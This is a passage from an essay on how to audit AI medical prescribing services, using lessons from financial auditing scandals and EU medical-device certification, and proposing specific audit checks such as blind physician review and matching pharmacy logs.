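A developer could pass an audit at the highest level while a service built on its model renews the wrong drug. A service can also be well built but depend on a supplier that changes its models without notice.

Audits of the system and of the firm can still support each other. Financial auditors have a method for this, because companies often hand their payroll or shareholder records to a contractor. One auditor examines the contractor's controls, and the auditors of all its customers can use the report. A "Type 1" report covers whether the controls were well designed on a given day, and a "Type 2" report covers whether they also worked over a period, usually six to twelve months. A similar report on an AI supplier could establish whether its dated versions stay fixed, how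 it warns customers of changes, and whether it ever penalised a model's written reasoning during training. Fifty state boards could then concentrate on the product instead of each asking the supplier the same questions.

### Too few auditors and no agreed standard

One objection to requiring audits is that hardly anyone is qualified to do them and there is no agreed method. *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI* states that no standards exist for auditing the safety and security of AI systems. An auditor of a prescribing service would have to understand medicine, software and language models, and few people know all three. If the law required audits immediately, firms with little skill might sell reassuring certificates, which could be worse than having no audit.

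When American laws of 1933 and 1934 required public companies to have their accounts audited, the profession had not yet written detailed auditing standards. In 1938 it emerged that the drug company McKesson & Robbins had about $19 million of fictitious assets, including warehouse stock. Its auditors had checked the paperwork without visiting the warehouses. Partly in response, the profession made it standard practice the following year to observe stocktaking and to contact the people who supposedly owed a company money.

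That history also shows why auditors need to be independent. In 2000, Arthur Andersen earned $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for other services to it. Enron collapsed the next year in an accounting scandal. Congress then restricted the other services that auditors could sell to companies they audit, moved the choice of auditor from a company's managers to its independent directors, and created a public board to inspect audit firms. In its 2023 inspections, the board found serious deficiencies in 46 per cent of the audits it reviewed. It chooses many of them because they look risky, so the average audit is probably better, but even a profession with detailed standards needs someone to check its work.

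Medical devices offer a closer parallel. A French company, PIP, secretly filled breast implants with industrial silicone while a German certifier was approving its quality management. The certifier announced its visits in advance, and the company hid the evidence. French inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010. European law now requires certifiers to visit each manufacturer unannounced at least once every five years, and generally limits a lead auditor to three years in a row with the same manufacturer.

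The stricter rules also caused the shortage predicted in the objection. When they took effect in May 2021, only about 20 certifiers had qualified, compared with more than 50 under the old law. Manufacturers couldn't get appointments, and in 2023 the EU extended the deadline for many older devices to 2027 or 2028. Regulators can reduce the demand for auditors by sharing them. Under the Medical Device Single Audit Program, one visit can serve the authorities of Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States.

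A licensing authority may be able to do these audits with a manageable number of people. Utah has had about 40 proposals. If each audit took four people six weeks, all 40 would take 960 weeks of work, or about 21 people working for a year. That is many more than the ten volunteer clinicians who were starting to review Doctronic's figures, but several states could share the teams and the cost.

The missing standard is harder, because accountants have detailed rules for what a correct set of accounts looks like, and nobody has written the equivalent for a good medical consultation. Accountants have a way of working without such rules, though. In an "agreed-upon procedures" engagement, the client lists specific checks, and the auditor carries them out and reports the findings without giving an overall opinion. An authority could ask for these:

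1. Submit every drug in the national catalogue and list any forbidden order that gets through.
2. Compare the live version with the one that the examiners tested.
3. Match a month of pharmacy orders against the log and count the missing entries.
4. Have two physicians judge 300 randomly chosen cases without seeing the system's decision.
5. Contact 200 patients and compare their accounts with the company's incident reports.

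A competent team could do all of this now, and another team could repeat it and compare the results. The authority, not the auditor, would then have to decide how many missing entries or bad renewals are too many. But an authority has no good reason to accept an auditor's general opinion that a system is "safe" or "trustworthy" until the profession has measured how often its auditors miss serious faults.
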